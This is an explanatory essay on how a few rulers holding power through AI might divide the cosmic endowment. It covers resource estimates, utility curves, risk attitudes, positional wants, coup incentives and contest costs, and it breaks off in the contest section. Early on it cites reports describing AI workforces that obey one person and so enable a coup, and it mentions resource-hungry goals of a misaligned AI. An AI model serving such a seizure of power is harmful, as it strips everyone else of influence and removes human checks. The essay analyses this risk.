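# Dividing astronomical resources among rulers whose preferences never saturate

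## What is there to divide, and what are preferences that never saturate?

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. On the usual picture of the universe, it is finite but very large, containing billions of galaxies. Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask how rival owners might divide it, and whether owners so rich would still have reason to fight. The answer depends partly on the size of the endowment, which physics determines, and partly on what each owner wants. Someone who would be content with one planet will judge the same offer very differently from someone who values the billionth galaxy as much as the first.

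The owners here are a few rulers who jointly hold power through AI and don't depend on mass support. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how such a group could arise. Today even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that do all three jobs and obey one person or a handful would remove that check. Making the systems reliably obedient does not solve this, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, because an AI that perfectly serves a commander staging a coup is itself the danger. Rulers with such a workforce don't need to give anyone outside the group a share to keep their support, so the open question is how the rulers divide resources among themselves.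 Most of the writing on that question concerns great powers, private owners or AI systems, so applying it to a ruling clique is an extension.

### The size of the stock

Power, in watts, is the simplest measure of the resources to be divided. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 trillion watts. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), gives figures for larger scales.

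| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy supply in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion |
| Starlight of all reachable galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 billion |

The Sun alone would give each of ten rulers about two trillion times the energy that all of humanity now uses.

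The figures for the Earth and the Sun are well known. The number of stars in the Milky Way is less certain, and *If the stars were given out today* uses the common estimate of 100 billion. The last row is the least certain because it depends on a model of the whole cosmos. Space is expanding, and on the standard model the expansion accelerates forever, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach only the galaxies that currently lie within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the affectable universe, and it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Galaxies differ enormously in size. Those 20 billion are together only a billion times as bright as the Milky Way, so the average one must be about a twentieth as bright as ours. The examples below treat all galaxies as equal.

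Delay loses only a tiny share of the resources. About three galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year, roughly one part in five billion of the stock, so rulers who argued for a thousand years before launching anything would lose about a five-millionth. Speed matters far more, because the reachable volume varies with the cube of the craft's speed. Craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed, or about 20 million galaxies. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a civilisation might never leave the Milky Way.

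It is also unclear how much of the matter anyone could use. About 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody yet knows how to handle, or gas between the galaxies, which may be too thin to gather. But rulers who learned to use black holes to extract energy from the remaining 2% would have much more to divide than the table suggests. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light.

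The greatest uncertainty concerns dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the acceleration. The standard model takes its density to be constant, but recent sky surveys have cast doubt on this. According to the review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), galaxy-mapping data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with other observations, favour a changing dark energy at up to 4.2 sigma, though errors in the observations may still be responsible. Physicists usually require five sigma before they announce a discovery. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used recalibrated supernova data alongside two other samples and found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, depending on the sample and the model. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a separate twenty-year survey do not quite fit the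 standard theory either.

The effect on the stock depends on how dark energy changes. If the expansion keeps accelerating, but more gently, the number of reachable galaxies stays finite and Ord's picture remains roughly right. If the acceleration stops for good, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears, although most matter may decay before anyone arrives and other civilisations may have got there first. The expansion could also reverse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one model in which the probability of eventual collapse is 93.8%, although the best-fitting solution does not collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, used the best fit of a different model to calculate a total lifespan of 33 billion years, of which 13.8 billion have already passed. That leaves less time than the 30 billion years Ord allows for light-speed travel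 to half of the reachable galaxies. The estimate of twenty billion galaxies therefore depends on the standard model, and it would have to be recalculated if the universe were to collapse on that schedule.

### Why compute comes down to energy and matter

Rulers whose power rests on AI might care more about computation than about starlight, but in the long run a claim to one is a claim to the other, because computation needs energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a device's energy limits how fast it can process information, and its degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent ways its parts can vary) limit how much it can process.

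Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, which Landauer's principle puts at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 20 °C that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the average modern computer uses millions of times as much, according to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023). So while the technology is still improving, a ruler with better chips could do far more computation than a rival with the same energy supply. Once both have reached the physical limits, that advantage is gone, and a ruler with twice the energy and matter has about twice the compute. Reversible computing, which erases nothing, avoids Landauer's minimum in principle, but correcting errors still means erasing bits.

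Because the formula depends on temperature, a joule can power more computation in a colder universe. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background radiation of space will be a trillionth as warm as it is now, which would allow a trillion times the computation for the same energy if temperature were the only limit. It probably won't be, since hardware may not work reliably at such temperatures, and other researchers question the whole strategy of waiting for the universe to cool. In any case, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue in *Universal Limits on Computation* that an accelerating universe puts a finite limit on all the information that any civilisation can ever process. *Superintelligence 8* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of the endowment as at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives.

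### Three kinds of ruler

Five rulers who split 20 billion galaxies equally would have four billion each. *If the stars were given out today* divides the stars among everyone alive in proportion to present wealth, and even people who own less than $10,000 would average about three billion stars each. The essayist finds it "hard to imagine anyone's appetites not being satisfied". Whether that is right depends on how a person's satisfaction grows with their share, which economists describe with a utility function.

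A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, here a quantity of galaxies, with higher numbers for outcomes the ruler prefers. The numbers also determine how the ruler chooses between gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result, and the ruler picks the option with the highest expected utility. The numbers do not measure pleasure, and their unit is arbitrary, because doubling every number in one ruler's utility function would change none of that ruler's choices. For the same reason, nobody can conclude that a ruler whose utility rises by five has gained more than another whose utility rises by three.

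Three rulers could value galaxies differently. The linear ruler's utility is the number of galaxies they have, *x*. The logarithmic ruler's utility is ln *x*, the natural logarithm of that number. The third ruler's utility rises by the same amount with each galaxy up to 100, and further galaxies add nothing.

| Ruler | Utility of *x* galaxies | Gain from 1 to 2 | Gain from 1 million to 2 million |
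|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *x* | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithmic | ln *x* | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hard ceiling | *x* up to 100, then 100 | 1 | 0 |

Since the units are arbitrary, only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The linear ruler gains a million times as much from the second doubling as from the first. The logarithmic ruler gains the same amount from every doubling, however large. The ruler with a ceiling is as eager for more resources as the linear ruler at the start, but no longer cares about gaining more by the end.

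Linear and logarithmic rulers both always want more, but the logarithmic ruler has diminishing returns. A logarithm has no upper limit, so this ruler's preferences never saturate, yet an extra galaxy adds 0.69 to the ruler's utility when the ruler has one galaxy and about 0.000001 when the ruler has a million. The practical difference is large because the stock is finite. Each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithmic ruler's utility, and going from one galaxy to 20 billion takes about 34 doublings. A logarithmic ruler with half the stock has made 33 of them, and so has about 97% of what could be gained by going from one galaxy to the whole stock, while a linear ruler with the same share has about half.

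A ruler can always want more and still have a ceiling on utility. If a ruler's utility is *x*/(*x* + 100), where *x* is the number of galaxies they hold, each new galaxy adds something, but the total approaches 1 without reaching it. With a million galaxies, the ruler already has 99.99% of that limit. Such preferences count as saturating because beyond some point more resources add almost nothing.

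Physics can also limit how many galaxies are useful to a ruler. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, observe that the expansion of the universe will eventually separate every gravitationally bound system from every other. A civilisation that values only places that can stay in contact would therefore gain little beyond the largest cluster of galaxies it could assemble. The nearby Virgo cluster has about a thousand galaxies. A ruler who wanted one connected realm might have no use for most of the 20 billion galaxies, but one who wanted as many happy minds as possible, wherever they were, would have a use for them all. Which of these preferences actual people have is an empirical question.

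### Gambles and certainty equivalents

A popular test for linear preferences is to offer a ruler a bet with a 60% chance of gaining one galaxy and a 40% chance of losing one. A ruler with linear preferences accepts at any level of wealth, because the bet is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 galaxies on average. A ruler who places no value on galaxies beyond the first 100 is indifferent to the bet when holding a million, but refuses it when holding exactly 100, because a win would add nothing and a loss would leave the ruler worse off.

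Whether the logarithmic ruler accepts the bet depends on its wealth. With two galaxies, the bet has an expected utility of 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 1 = 0.66, which is less than the 0.69 from keeping the two, so the ruler refuses. With three galaxies, the bet has an expected utility of 1.109, which is more than the 1.099 from keeping the three, so the ruler accepts. A logarithmic ruler with billions of galaxies passes the test as easily as a linear one, so the test is weak at the scale where people want to use it.

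A bet whose stakes grow with the holdings can distinguish the two rulers. Suppose a bet offers a 60% chance of increasing a ruler's holdings by half and a 40% chance of losing half. The linear ruler accepts, because the average gain is 10%. The logarithmic ruler refuses, whether the holdings are two galaxies or ten billion, and at these odds will refuse any bet that stakes more than about 39% of them. Contests for control of everything involve stakes this large.

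The certainty equivalent puts a figure on such attitudes. It is the guaranteed amount that a party values exactly as much as a given gamble. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* has an example with two great powers, each with a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of everything against all opposition. Put two rulers in their place, and suppose that the winner takes all of the 20 billion galaxies except one, which the loser keeps. For a logarithmic ruler the calculation runs as follows:

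- The expected utility of the contest is ½ ln(20 billion) + ½ ln(1) = ½ × 23.72 + 0 = 11.86.
- The certainty equivalent is the number of galaxies whose logarithm is 11.86, which is about 141,000.

The logarithmic ruler would trade an even chance at the reachable universe for any guaranteed holding above 141,000 galaxies, or 0.0007% of the stock. That threshold, called the certainty equivalent, is 10 billion galaxies for the linear ruler and 50.5 for the ruler with a ceiling of 100. Economists call a ruler risk-averse when its certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff, as with the logarithmic ruler and the ruler with the ceiling, and risk-neutral when the two are equal, as with the linear ruler.

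The logarithmic figure depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1% of the galaxies instead of a single one, the certainty equivalent would rise to about two billion, a tenth of the stock. The prospect of near-total loss makes a logarithmic ruler cautious, much more than the size of the prize does.

Despite the doubts about cosmology, only the ruler with a ceiling needs to know how many reachable galaxies there are. If the universe held ten times as many, and the winner's and loser's holdings both grew tenfold, the certainty equivalents of the linear and logarithmic rulers would also grow tenfold, so each would ask for the same percentage of the stock as before.

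### When a division is zero-sum

A situation is zero-sum when whatever one party gains, by its own measure, another loses. Let two linear rulers, A and B, split a fixed stock of *N* galaxies, and let each value only what that ruler holds. If A has *x* galaxies, B has *N* − *x*. Their utilities are also *x* and *N* − *x*, and these add up to *N* however the rulers draw the line. Moving a thousand galaxies from B to A raises A's utility by a thousand and lowers B's by a thousand. (The total is *N* and not zero, but subtracting a constant from a utility function changes no choices, so game theorists treat the two cases alike.)

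Two rulers with linear utility have directly opposed interests only if every part of that set-up holds. If fighting destroys galaxies, the stock is no longer fixed, and if A cares what B does with B's share, the two utilities no longer mirror each other.

Two logarithmic rulers also compete for every galaxy, since only one of them can have it. They differ from linear rulers in their attitude to risk. Given a choice between equal halves and the winner-take-nearly-all contest above, both logarithmic rulers choose the halves, because each values the contest only as much as a certain 141,000 galaxies, and a half-share is 10 billion. Agreeing to split the galaxies makes both better off, which is impossible in a zero-sum situation. Two linear rulers have no such reason to agree, because each values half of the galaxies exactly as much as an even chance of nearly all of them.

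## Would rulers' wants level off?

The human body limits most of what rulers could buy for themselves. A ruler can eat only so many dinners and sleep in one palace at a time, and the hundredth palace adds much less than the second. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point to the biology behind this. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of anything repeated. The desire for safety levels off too, because little danger remains once medicine has dealt with disease and ageing. One planet could probably supply all of this, while each of five equal rulers would have four billion galaxies.

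Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, do similar arithmetic for a whole population. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay everyone alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year. They call values "resource-satiable" if a small share of a large stock can satisfy them, and think that many values can be almost fully satisfied this way, at least across reasonable levels of spending. They also expect power to have diminishing returns. They suggest that most people would rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives.

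Bostrom (2024) extends the claim to galaxies in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He writes that human values appear "quite resource-satiable" because we would much prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1% chance of using 100. A linear ruler, who values each additional galaxy equally, would be indifferent because both options yield one galaxy on average. Bostrom contrasts human values with the "resource-hungry" goals that an AI might have if its developers failed to align it. His evidence for the claim about human values is an intuition held by people who have never controlled resources on that scale.

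### What studies of income can show

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from research on income and wellbeing. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* reviews the literature and reports the standard finding that people with higher incomes are happier, but that extra income matters less the more a person has. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth sampled people's feelings during their daily lives and found that wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The difference in wellbeing between people earning $20,000 and $40,000 a year was therefore about the same as between people earning $200,000 and $400,000. He found no plateau above $75,000.

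Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had earlier found that happiness stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the newer data in *Income and emotional well-being* and found this plateau only among the least happy 20% of people. They put the threshold for that group at $100,000. Fortune's *How much money do you need to be happy* (2023) explains that above this income, money does not relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement and depression. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the three researchers took this threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the new data. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* also reviews some other studies that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

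The joint study could not establish whether the pattern continues above $500,000 a year. Killingsworth studied richer people in *Money and Happiness* (2024), comparing 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two wealthy groups, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people earning between $15,000 and $30,000 averaged just above 4, those earning about $100,000 averaged 4.6, and the wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. This is compatible with steeply diminishing returns, because many more doublings of income separate a multimillionaire from a middle earner than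 separate a middle earner from a poor one. Killingsworth warns that the comparison does not prove that money causes the satisfaction.

All this evidence covers only a very small part of the range that matters for rulers. Going from $15,000 a year to $500,000 is about five doublings. Four billion galaxies give off about 3.5 × 10⁴² times the power an average person uses today, which is about 141 doublings.

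Small errors in the measured curve become enormous over such a distance. Economists describe how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises with the elasticity of marginal utility, written η. The value of an extra dollar to someone with income *c* is proportional to *c*<sup>−η</sup>. Doubling someone's income therefore halves the value of a further dollar when η is 1, which is the case of logarithmic utility, and cuts it to a quarter when η is 2. If starting resources are set to 1, multiplying them by *c* raises utility by (*c*<sup>1−η</sup> − 1)/(1 − η), or by ln *c* when η is exactly 1. This gain has an upper limit if η is even slightly above 1, and no limit otherwise.

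The table compares three values of η, using energy in place of income at the cosmic scale. The units make the first extra dollar equally valuable in every row.

| Elasticity η | Gain from $15,000 to $500,000 a year | Gain from today's average energy use to 4 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 180,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.5 | 98 |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | 10 |

Survey data could hardly distinguish these curves. Halfway along the five doublings, a person would have received 46%, 50% or 54% of the gain available in that range, depending on the curve. Yet at the scale of galaxies, one curve has stopped rising while another is still climbing steeply, so even a perfect study of today's incomes could leave open whether rulers' wants level off.

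The survey scale also has a top score of 7. From low incomes up to $100,000 a year, satisfaction rises by roughly a quarter of a point each time income doubles. At that rate, a respondent would reach 7 after about ten more doublings, at around $100 million a year, and could not report any improvement beyond that. In addition, utility concerns choices rather than feelings, so a ruler might take a billionth galaxy even if it brought no more happiness.

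### The want that saturates slowest

A person has many wants, and they can level off at different rates. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) to predict how extremely rich owners would spend. An owner with few resources spends them where they make the most difference, usually on food, safety and comfort. Each further unit spent there adds less, until the owner gains more by spending the next unit on something that saturates more slowly. As the owner's holdings grow, the quickly satisfied wants take a shrinking fraction of them, and most goes to whichever want saturates slowest.

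Suppose a ruler's utility is ln *c* + *bg*, where *c* is the number of galaxies spent on wants with diminishing returns, *g* is the number spent on a linear want, and *b* is the strength of that want. An extra galaxy adds about 1/*c* to utility if spent on the wants with diminishing returns and *b* if spent on the linear want. These amounts are equal when *c* = 1/*b*, so the ruler spends the first 1/*b* galaxies on the wants with diminishing returns and any others on the linear want.

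If *b* is 0.001, a ruler would devote the first 1,000 galaxies to the logarithmic wants and any beyond that to the linear want. For a ruler with 500 galaxies, one more adds 0.002 if used for the logarithmic wants and only 0.001 if used for the linear want. A ruler with 2,000 galaxies would split them equally between the two, and one with four billion would devote all but 1,000 to the linear want.

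The linear want can be extremely weak. For a ruler with four billion galaxies, it eventually takes over if *b* is greater than one four-billionth. Even if the linear want were 10⁴² times weaker than the same logarithmic wants at an average person's present level of energy use, the last galaxy would still go to it. The outcome therefore depends on whether a ruler has any linear want, however small. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn similarly conclude that in a very rich world it matters more that altruism is above zero than that it is strong. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and only slightly about animals. This planner permits factory farming when the economy is small, but at some level of wealth even slight concern is enough to end it. The same arithmetic would also favor a slight wish for monuments.

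Someone who would give up almost nothing to satisfy a want in ordinary life may not have that want at all. Nobody could detect a want 10⁴² times weaker than the desire for comfort, in themselves or anyone else. The model also adds the ruler's wants together, so each galaxy spent on monuments is worth the same whatever else the ruler has. If a ruler enjoyed monuments only while there was time to visit them, the want for monuments would level off when the ruler's leisure did.

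A ruler can also spend nearly everything on one want without being as willing to gamble as a linear ruler. The table applies the earlier contest, an even chance of one galaxy or nearly all 20 billion, to rulers with different values of *b*.

| Holdings at which the linear want takes over | Its share of 4 billion galaxies | Certainty equivalent of the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 galaxies | more than 99.99% | just under 10 billion galaxies |
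| 1 million galaxies | 99.98% | 9.99 billion |
| 1 billion galaxies | 75% | 420 million |
| Never (no linear want) | 0% | 141,000 |

The rulers in the top two rows treat the contest almost exactly as a purely linear ruler would. The ruler whose linear want takes over at a billion galaxies would devote three-quarters of an equal share to that want. But this ruler would trade an even chance at nearly the whole universe for a guaranteed share of about 2%, because losing would leave the more urgent logarithmic wants unmet.

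Under the same model, Bostrom's choice between one sure galaxy and a 1% chance of 100 cannot settle how rich rulers would behave. Take the ruler whose linear want takes over at 1,000 galaxies. With ten galaxies, this ruler gains about four times as much utility from the sure galaxy as from the gamble. With a billion, the ruler is indifferent, because the next galaxy would serve a different want. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that, in bargaining, people with preferences of this form are easy to satisfy at first but have linear preferences for more once they are very rich.

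However, a ruler's slowest-saturating want need not be linear. If its value grew with the square root of the galaxies spent on it, the ruler would eventually spend almost everything on it rather than on the logarithmic wants, but each galaxy would still add less than the last. A ruler who cared only about that want would value the contest about as much as a guaranteed quarter of the stock, half as much as a linear ruler would. If every want has a ceiling, the ruler's wants do eventually level off.

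### Selfish wants without a ceiling

Some people find the argument reassuring because they expect altruism to be the slowest-saturating want. One person can use only so much comfort, but there may be no limit to the number of others who could benefit. On this view, even a slightly generous ruler would spend almost everything on helping others. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that almost everything would go to the slowest-saturating want, but reply that a selfish want can be linear too. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000 copies. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to themselves, knowing that the shrines help no one.

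These wants use resources in different ways. A single long life needs little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the energy the Sun gives off in ten billion years, if a ruler could store it all, would power one brain for about 2 × 10³⁵ years. A second star would double that, but only if the energy could be stored, and matter itself lasted, that long. A ruler who had become a digital mind could also use energy to think faster, and so experience more subjective years in each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the returns to be close to linear at low speeds, but expect each further increase to require more resources as hardware nears its physical limits.

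Copies avoid these limits because a ruler can run a million of them side by side. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ emulated lives comes to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ per galaxy if spread evenly over 20 billion galaxies, and a ruler who wants as many copies as possible has a use for every one. Whether this counts as self-interest depends on what the ruler thinks a copy is, since a ruler who regards copies as strangers has no selfish reason to make them. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one.

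The same reasoning applies to creating other people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the endowment is so large that there is "plenty to go around". *Superintelligence 25*, from an online reading guide to the book, replies that this is true on some values and false on others. If a ruler wants to maximize total wellbeing and each person gets diminishing returns from resources, the ruler can keep creating people until resources are no longer plentiful. Each inhabitant might then be easy to satisfy while the ruler still valued every additional galaxy as much as the last.

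An ideology can have the same effect. A ruler who wants every world to follow one religion gains from each extra world, and one who wants to protect the cosmos from development gains from each galaxy left untouched. Both would compete for galaxies as persistently as the builder of shrines. A ruler who wants a complete collection might value the last galaxy more than the first, and would then prefer an even chance of owning everything to a guaranteed half. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for such increasing returns, and their argument implies that such a want would eventually outcompete even a linear one.

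### Positional goods

A positional good is something a person wants to have more of than a rival does. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an owner who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival. If rulers A and B both want this, each installation that widens A's lead lowers B's standing by the same amount. Another 20 billion galaxies would not satisfy both rulers, since only one can be ahead. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about pleasure from status or power over others, which they call "structurally scarce".

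A ruler with positional wants can benefit when a rival loses resources, unlike a ruler with linear preferences over only their own holdings. Suppose that A and B each have ten billion galaxies, and an accident destroys five billion of B's. A gains nothing if A's preferences are linear in this way, but if A cares about the difference between their holdings, A gains as much as from acquiring five billion new galaxies. A discovery that doubled both rulers' holdings would benefit a ruler with linear or logarithmic preferences, but not one who cares only about relative shares.

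Rulers who compete for rank can waste resources they want for other purposes. If two rulers each use a billion galaxies to build monuments and neither gets ahead, both would have done better to build one monument each. The contest for first place would still be zero-sum, but an agreement to limit building would leave both with more for everything else. Rulers might also care about different rankings. If one wants the largest territory and another wants the finest art, both could be first.

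The income studies cannot show how common positional wants are. A billionaire may be more satisfied than a teacher because of what the money buys, or because of being richer than almost everyone else. If rank explains much of the difference, the desire for absolute wealth levels off faster than the surveys suggest, while the desire to outrank others does not level off at all. Members of a ruling clique would already be far above everyone outside it, so they would probably compare themselves with one another.

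### How the rich spend their money now

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what they earn, which suggests that great wealth does not reliably turn people's spending towards others. Billionaires together own around $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%, and they give around $50 billion a year to philanthropy. In the wider population, MacAskill and Moorhouse see very little correlation between wealth and the proportion that people give, and within rich countries the correlation may be negative. In 2018, Bostrom and colleagues put the average philanthropic rate of the ten richest Americans at 10%, but they did not say whether this was a share of income or of wealth, so the figure may not be comparable.

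The 6% figure is modest evidence against the hope that altruism saturates slowest. It is weaker evidence about whether the donors' other wants have levelled off, because billionaires presumably do not consume most of the remaining 94% either, and leave much of it invested. They might do that to keep control of a company, to give the money away later, or because there is nothing else worth buying. These motives have very different implications for someone with a billion galaxies, and the yearly total of gifts is not enough to tell them apart.

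The rate at which billionaires give today could overstate how much rulers would spend on others. Some of that giving earns billionaires public approval or lower taxes, which would matter less to a ruler who depended on nobody's support. Billionaires also cannot yet buy a thousand more years of life or a million copies of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced technology to give people more ways to spend on themselves, which would further weaken the case for expecting rulers to be generous. However, a ruler with millions of times more wealth might find it easier to give.

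### Do patient owners end up with more?

Even if few people have unlimited wants, those who do might come to own most of the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one way this could happen. Most people discount the future: they value a benefit less the later it arrives, so they spend more now. Those who don't discount it save more, and their savings grow. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, but one spends 4% of their wealth each year and the other 1%. After a century, the one who spends less has about 19 times as much as the other, or 95% of their combined wealth.

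Patience is different from having linear wants, though the two can reinforce each other. An owner with logarithmic utility who doesn't discount the future still wants to spread spending over time. Planning for a thousand years, such an owner would spend about 0.1% of the holdings in the first year. An equally patient owner with linear utility would spend nothing until the end, because a dollar saved today buys more later. Saving therefore gives linear owners a slight advantage over other patient owners, and gives both a large advantage over impatient ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it does not favour altruists over owners who want to build shrines, because selfish or ideological owners can be just as patient.

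Several things could stop this process among rulers. If they divide everything early and the division lasts, savers have no time to overtake the others, although MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that patient owners could gain control of more of the distant future through trade. Compound growth also has a limit, because saving can't create more galaxies once the rulers have claimed every reachable one. Finally, Bostrom and colleagues expect that people who could live for an extremely long time would care more about distant benefits, since they might be there to enjoy them. Rulers with such lifespans might all be patient, in which case patience would give none of them an advantage.

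### Would people who seize power want more than others?

MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that very few people today have linear preferences about the cosmos, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But they expect such preferences to spread for other reasons. Reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI may make people more likely to adopt them, and enormous wealth may bring out slow-saturating wants that people never had reason to act on. They roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would still make up only 1% of those with linear preferences.

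A handful of rulers would not be a random sample of humanity, so these proportions may not apply to them. How they gained power could matter more. Suppose someone who controls 10% of all resources can attempt a coup, gaining everything if it succeeds and keeping 0.001% if it fails. If their utility is linear in resources, they would go ahead if the chance of success were above 10%. If it is logarithmic, they would need a chance of about 80%, because losing nearly everything would lower their utility far more than winning would raise it. Coups with a chance of success between 10% and 80% would therefore attract people with linear wants and deter people with logarithmic ones. Bostrom and colleagues claim that most people prefer a secure hold on their own lives to a gamble on ruling others. That would then be least true of the people who ended up in charge.

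However, a risky coup is weak evidence that a particular ruler's wants don't level off. Plotters may overestimate their chances or fear a rival will strike first, and someone who expects to lose everything anyway risks little by trying. The filter also works only if coups are dangerous. If control of a loyal AI workforce made a coup almost certain to succeed, cautious people whose wants level off would have reason to attempt it too.

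## Why might rivalry persist amid plenty?

A ruler who expects to become vastly richer by cooperating has a great deal to lose from a fight. The engineer Eric Drexler bases an optimistic argument on this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He assumes logarithmic utility, so a party's gain depends on how many times over its holdings grow. Suppose two parties each hold half of a stock that will grow a thousandfold if they cooperate. A party that keeps its half ends up with 1,000 times what it had, a utility gain of ln 1,000 = 6.9. A party that takes 90% ends up with 1,800 times what it had, a gain of ln 1,800 = 7.5, which is less than 10% larger. If the stock grew by only 50%, the gains would be 0.4 and 1.0, so taking 90% would more than double the benefit.

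A greedy party also risks opposition, and a conflict could destroy the growth altogether. Drexler gives no figures for this risk, so the table uses a simple case in which an attempt to take 90% either succeeds, or ruins the expansion and leaves both parties where they started. It gives the chance of success above which the attempt is better than sharing equally.

| Final stock as a multiple of the original | Logarithmic party | Linear party |
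|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 56% |
| 20 billion | 98% | 56% |

If the resources could grow enormously, a party with logarithmic utility must be almost certain of success before it will give up a guaranteed half for a chance at 90%. A party with linear utility never needs much more than an even chance, because it values 90% of any stock 1.8 times as much as half.

Even for logarithmic rulers, the argument depends on timing, because the prospect of abundance restrains them most before the expansion happens. Drexler stresses that they must face a single decision about a large expansion that has not happened yet. Once the stock has grown and each ruler holds half, the growth is no longer at risk. Going from half to 90% then adds 0.59 to a logarithmic ruler's utility, whether the stock is 20 galaxies or 20 billion. If failure meant falling to 10%, the ruler would need a 73%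 chance of success to justify the attempt in either case.

According to a related argument, coups become less tempting as people's selfish wants saturate. Norway was already a rich democracy when oil made it much richer, and it stayed democratic. But Norway is only one country, and oil never made up nearly all of its economy. The argument also applies only if wants do saturate. Take the earlier plotter, who stakes a 10% share of everything on a coup and keeps almost nothing if it fails. If the plotter's utility is *x*/(*x* + 100), which has a ceiling, the coup is worth trying when its chance of success exceeds 55% for a stock of 1,000 galaxies, but 99.9% for a stock of a million. The threshold stays at 80% for the logarithmic plotter and 10% for the linear plotter, regardless of the size of the stock.

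### What a contest costs

Economists model struggles over a prize as contests, in which each rival spends resources to improve their chance of winning. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the standard model. In its simplest form, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of all the spending. If ruler *i* spends *G*<sub>i</sub>, all the rulers together spend *S*, and the prize is worth *V*, a linear ruler's expected gain is

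(*G*<sub>i</sub>/*S*) × *V* − *G*<sub>i</sub>.

If ruler *i* spends *G*<sub>i</sub> out of a total *S* spent by all rulers, one more unit raises that ruler's chance of winning by about (*S* − *G*<sub>i</sub>)/*S*². The ruler keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by the prize's value *V*, falls to one unit. If *n* identical rulers each spend *G*, then *S* = *nG* and the condition becomes (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*G*) = 1. Each therefore spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and together they use up resources worth (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize.

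| Rulers | Each spends | Share of the prize burnt | Each gains on average | Each would gain from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

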